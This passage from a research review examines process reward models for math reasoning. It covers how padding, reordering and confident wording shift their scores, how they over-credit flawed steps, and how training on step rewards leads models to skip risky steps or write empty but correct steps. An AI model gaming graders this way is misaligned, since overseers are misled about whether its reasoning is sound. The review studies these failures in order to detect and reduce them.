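Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the input to reward models without changing the solution steps. In their main test, a small PRM from the Skywork family scored 32 solutions to each problem, and they measured how much each score changed. Removing the question changed the scores least, pairing a solution with the wrong question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K.

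They conclude that reward models check whether the text is consistent and do not understand the problem. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because a careful teacher would produce much the same pattern of scores. A solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so a teacher can check most of the working for 36 + 59 without seeing the question. If the question is changed to 41 + 59, the same working is wrong, and the teacher should lower its score.

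They also removed parts of the traces. Removing the second half generally changed the scores more than removing the first half, and removing every step except the final answer changed them most. This is probably due in part to the scoring rule, which used the last step's score for the whole trace. With the second half removed, that score came from a step in the middle of the original trace.

A more practical test is whether the PRM can still pick good solutions. These are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks when a PRM chose among several solutions by one model:

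| What the PRM read | Qwen 7B, best of 16 | Llama 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| (No PRM) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and whole trace | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Whole trace, no question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of trace | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of trace | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Whole trace, wrong question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

The PRMs kept roughly three quarters or more of their benefit without the question. The PRM for the Llama solutions did worse than no PRM when given the wrong question, so it was clearly using the question when it had one. "Causality" in the paper's title refers to the logical link between a problem and its solution, and the experiments don't test whether a trace caused the model's answer.

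PRMs also differ in how their scores respond to changes in the question or the reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired traces with unrelated questions. A larger Skywork PRM's score typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score mostly stayed high. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen PRM gave some traces a score of 0 and left other scores almost unchanged. Rewording a trace usually changed either PRM's score by less than 0.1. Optimising against a PRM makes its scores much less dependable, because it can produce high scores for reasoning that is still wrong.

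### Padding, reordering and confident wording

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed the presentation of a trace and tried to keep its logic intact. They started with traces by a Llama model on 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model insert an error into half of them. They then altered the traces in three ways:

- They padded the trace with steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones.
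- They reordered steps, but only where no step would come before another that it needed.
- They added confident phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

Three annotators checked 500 of the altered traces. The reasoning was still valid in 96.4% of the padded traces, 88.7% of the reordered ones and 98.9% of those with confident phrases. The researchers removed invalid cases, which left 4,687 traces.

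If a PRM's scores track correctness, these changes should not weaken the correlation between score and correctness. The table gives that correlation before and after each change, worked out from the published losses:

| Grader | Original | Padded | Reordered | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
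| DeepSeek PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Padding hurt the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs most, while reordering hurt Math-Shepherd and Skywork most. Confident phrases had little effect on any of them. The small Llama judge started with a lower correlation than four of the PRMs, but its correlation barely fell.

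The first column shows that even the best PRM's scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with correctness before anyone altered the traces. This may be partly because Shihab and colleagues counted a trace as correct if its final answer was right. A PRM that rightly gave a low score to a trace with flawed reasoning but a right answer would have lowered its own correlation.

Padding can also raise a score directly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave 47.6% of the padded traces a score more than 10% higher than before. If a trace's score is the mean of its step scores, simple arithmetic shows when this happens. For k original steps and m added ones,

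change in score = m ÷ (k + m) × (mean score of added steps − mean score of original steps)

The four steps in the earlier trace scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.75. Adding four restatements that score 0.95 each would raise the mean to 0.85, although the bad step is still there. The minimum would stay at 0.30 if the original steps kept their scores. This may be why Tiwari and colleagues, who used the minimum for the Qwen PRM, found that extra wording hardly mattered.

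Reasoning models often restate and recheck their work. A process reward model (PRM) that rewards this may score their traces higher whether or not the key step is right.

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. Penalising length helped against padding but not against reordering, which leaves the length unchanged. Checking for unusually high scores caught almost none of the altered traces, because their scores were within the normal range. Combining the PRM with a judge worked best, but detection rates were still modest.

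### Why PRMs over-credit wrong steps

The Qwen PRM's most common mistake on PRMBench was to pass faulty steps. Agrawal and colleagues call this over-crediting and attribute it to the imbalance in step labels. Suppose 73% of a PRM's training labels are "correct", and the PRM cannot distinguish right steps of a certain kind from wrong ones. A score of about 0.73 for those steps minimises the cross-entropy loss, so at a threshold of 0.5 the PRM passes all of them. Wrong steps that look plausible are likely to pass this way because they are hard to distinguish from right ones.

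The explanation is reasonable, but the 73% figure comes from PRM800K, and the Qwen PRM learned from different labels.

Over-crediting does more harm than the opposite mistake when a PRM selects solutions. If p is the share of sound solutions and α is the share of flawed ones that the PRM passes, and it passes every sound one, then with many samples

chance of selecting a sound solution = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)α)

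If half the solutions are sound and α = 0.6, a solution that passes has a 62.5% chance of being sound. Further sampling cannot improve that chance because flawed solutions keep passing too. A PRM that rejects some sound solutions but never passes a flawed one doesn't have this limit, and only needs more samples before a sound solution passes. In training, giving a wrong step too much credit reinforces it.

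PRISM counters this by training on pairs of right and wrong continuations, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(r_right − r_wrong)

Here r_right and r_wrong are the PRM's scores for the right and wrong continuations, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each pair contains one of each, so giving both a high score does not improve the training objective.

Human labels yielded about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues brought the total to roughly 220,000 by treating later steps from the same trace as wrong continuations. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct, but it doesn't belong directly after the first line. These added pairs could help a PRM detect Miracle Steps, which also jump ahead to a correct result.

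Retraining the PRM with PRISM cut the share of faulty steps it accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, though the PRM also rejected more good steps. Training on extra examples with the ordinary loss lowered the share only to 67.0%, so most of the improvement depended on the comparisons.

Training with PRISM had mixed results. Using it as the reward instead of the original Qwen PRM raised a small model's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 3.6% to 9.6% on a set of competition problems, but lowered it slightly on two other benchmarks. These figures measure only whether answers were correct, so they don't show whether the model's reasoning improved.

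### Flawed positives during training

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, studied how flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) affect a model during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards these as much as sound solutions. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, Ding, Zhang and colleagues found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct answers from three open models. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at around 30%.

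They argue that flawed positives help at first and hurt later. Early in training, a model seldom produces a sound solution to a hard problem, so a flawed solution with the right answer gives training something to reinforce. Once the model can solve the problem properly, rewarding flawed solutions only preserves the flawed reasoning. When they gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually scored higher on the 2024 AIME.

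FAPO makes the change from encouragement to penalty automatic. A sound solution earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model attempts each problem eight times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the average for that problem:

| Stage | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong | Average reward | Effect on flawed positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | Strengthened, since 0 is above average |
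| Late | 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | Weakened, since 0 is below average |

The switch comes when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. But the early benefit may be fairly small. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 with no penalty, 36.8 with the standard switch, and 39.6 with an earlier switch, at one sound solution for every two wrong ones.

Running Qwen3-32B on every attempt would be too slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect flawed positives. Its reward depended on whether its verdict was right and, for a flawed positive that it caught, on how close it came to the first error:

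reward = 1 − |predicted step − actual step| ÷ number of steps

This makes a lucky "flawed" verdict worth less than one that finds the error. On ProcessBench traces with correct answers, the detector caught 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of its flags were right. Before this training, the same model caught 97.9%, but only 69.4% of its flags were right, because it objected to minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. The detector sees the reference answer, but this doesn't reveal which traces are flawed, since every trace it grades has the right answer.

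A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with FAPO did better than one trained on answers alone. The last four columns give the flawed share of correct answers, first as Qwen3-32B judged it and then as people did in a small check:

| Problems | Accuracy: answer reward | Accuracy: FAPO | Judge: answer reward | Judge: FAPO | People: answer reward | People: FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
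| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The judge's figures are not independent of the training, because Qwen3-32B both graded the results and labelled the examples used to train the detector that supplied the penalty. The human check also found fewer flawed solutions, 9 in 60 instead of 15, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The highest rates are on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions are the easiest to guess.

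The traces also became shorter during training. Ding and colleagues welcome this and suggest that an answer reached only through long self-correction can count as a kind of flawed positive. This standard is questionable for faithfulness, because a trace that contains a mistake and its explicit correction may be an accurate record of the reasoning. Training that discourages such traces could make the text cleaner but less informative.

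They also tried a reward equal to the proportion of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only steps in which it had very high confidence, and its early gains stalled. The reward penalized errors in the written steps but not gaps in the argument, so leaving out a risky step was the safest way to score well. Such omissions produce the unexplained jumps that most clearly suggest an unfaithful trace.

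### Rewarding agreement with documents

Some training studies reward context faithfulness, which is whether reasoning steps agree with documents in the prompt. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) measures this property and also accepts claims that follow logically from the documents. A model that misreads a document and writes down its misreading fails this test, even though the trace may show exactly what went wrong.

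Annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 traces from ten models. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This percentage is not the share of right answers that rest on unfaithful steps. It also doesn't estimate how often such traces occur in normal use, because the researchers chose traces on which judge models disagreed.

The figure also does not show that half of these answers came from hidden computation. Suppose the question is which of two directors was born first, and the documents give 1936 and 1959. A trace that misreads 1936 as 1938 contains an unfaithful step but still leads to the right answer, because 1938 is also before 1959.

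Pham and colleagues then trained three sizes of Qwen model with a reward for correct answers, either alone or with a score from a PRM that had learned from GRACE's labels. Two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, rated the faithfulness of the resulting steps from 0 to 100:

| Model | Judge | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
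| 1.7B | Qwen | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 1.7B | Gemma | 68.2 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| 4B | Qwen | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 4B | Gemma | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 8B | Qwen | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 8B | Gemma | 78.4 | 77.5 | 79.8 |

The step reward clearly helped the smallest model, which also answered more questions correctly. The two larger models' ratings rose by only about one to two points overall. Rewarding answers alone lowered the ratings of the smallest and largest models.

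Using a second judge improves on FAPO's evaluation, but neither judge is fully independent of the PRM. The Qwen judge was one of three models that labelled the PRM's training data, and another was a Gemma model closely related to the second judge. Their agreement may partly reflect standards the PRM learned from those labels.

### Correct steps that add nothing

A reward for correct steps can also encourage pointless ones. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied document. When the final answer was right, each sentence of the trace received a reward of 1 if a checking model classified it as supported by the document, and −1 otherwise. The models began to write steps that were "correct yet provide no information gain".

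For the sum 36 + 59, a model can easily write steps that do none of the adding: "The first number is 36. The second number is 59. We need to add them." All three sentences are true and agree with the question, so a grader that checks them one by one has no reason to mark any of them down.

To discourage this, Nie and colleagues reduced the reward when a sentence meant nearly the same thing as an earlier one, and the reduction grew each time the model returned to the same point. A separate penalty covered repeated phrases. Without the penalty for empty steps, the share of answers that the document supported fell from 79.8% to 77.9% on average for one small model, and answer accuracy fell from 62.3% to 61.1%. The penalty catches repetition, but a model could still pad its trace with new statements that are true but irrelevant.

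Most of the benefit came from resampling. When the checker found an unsupported sentence, the method cut the trace there and had the model continue from the sentences before it, so that training could compare the two continuations. Without resampling, the document supported only 67.2% of answers, up from 66.2% before training. The direct step reward and its penalties therefore did little for this measure by themselves, although answer accuracy still rose.

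The same researchers tested whether mistakes in a model's reasoning matter when its answer is correct. They took unsupported statements from traces with correct answers and had GPT-5.2 write new questions that depended on them. The two small models they tested gave unfaithful answers to 59% and 49% of these questions. The rates are inflated because the researchers kept whichever of five candidate questions caused the most errors. But the result suggests that some of the mistaken statements reflected real misreadings by the model. In those cases, the flawed sentence may have faithfully recorded a mistake that didn't affect the first answer.

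*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, that rewards for factual accuracy can produce chains of true but irrelevant statements. Its method checks whether each step uses the evidence the question requires. In a successful attempt, steps that do get full reinforcement and other steps get less. This check is harder to satisfy with padding than a simple check for truth. But it tests only context faithfulness, since a model could recall the answer and then cite the right passages.

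### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a model's average step score rises after training. At least three different changes could produce the rise.

Training on process reward scores may make a model's written reasoning more correct without making it more faithful. Suppose a model adding the numbers from 1 to 100 used to write "50 pairs of 100 make 5,050" and after training writes "50 pairs of 101 make 5,050". If it recalled the answer from memory both times, the corrected working is still not how it got the answer.

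A process reward score may rise only because the text looks better to the grader. The model may have added restatements, dropped the steps it was unsure of, or learned which errors the grader overlooks. The padding in EST-PRM, the skipped steps in FAPO and the empty steps in the document experiments show that such changes can raise scores or result from training to raise them.

Alternatively, the answer may have come to depend more on the text. This would also tend to raise the scores of traces with correct answers, because a serious error in the text would more often make the answer wrong. Of the three changes, only this one makes the reasoning more faithful.

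A score from the same kind of judge cannot tell these apart, because it rises in all three cases. Other tests can:

| What changed | Judge's score | Independent check of the steps | Effect of editing a key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is sounder | Rises | Finds fewer errors | The answer changes no more often than before |
| The text looks better | Rises | Finds as many errors as before | The answer changes no more often than before |
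| The answer depends more on the text | Rises | Finds fewer errors behind correct answers | The answer changes more often |

An independent check requires human review, formal verification or at least a grader that wasn't used in training. It can rule out the second explanation, but it gives similar results for the first and third. Distinguishing those two requires intervening on the reasoning both before and after training, for example by editing a step or cutting the trace short.

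If the small human check is right, the evidence for FAPO fits the first or third explanation; if it is wrong, the evidence could also fit the second. The two judges' ratings for GRACE are consistent with all three. Both studies report higher accuracy, but that doesn't distinguish among the explanations, since a model can become more accurate while relying less on its trace. Nie and colleagues evaluated their traces with a different model from the one that supplied the reward. They also singled out the sentences most relevant to each answer. For one model's correct answers, the share of these sentences with unsupported claims fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. That makes a purely cosmetic improvement less likely, but it measures how well the important sentences match the document, not whether the answer depends on them more than before. Applying Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance before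 and after training on step scores would test that directly.
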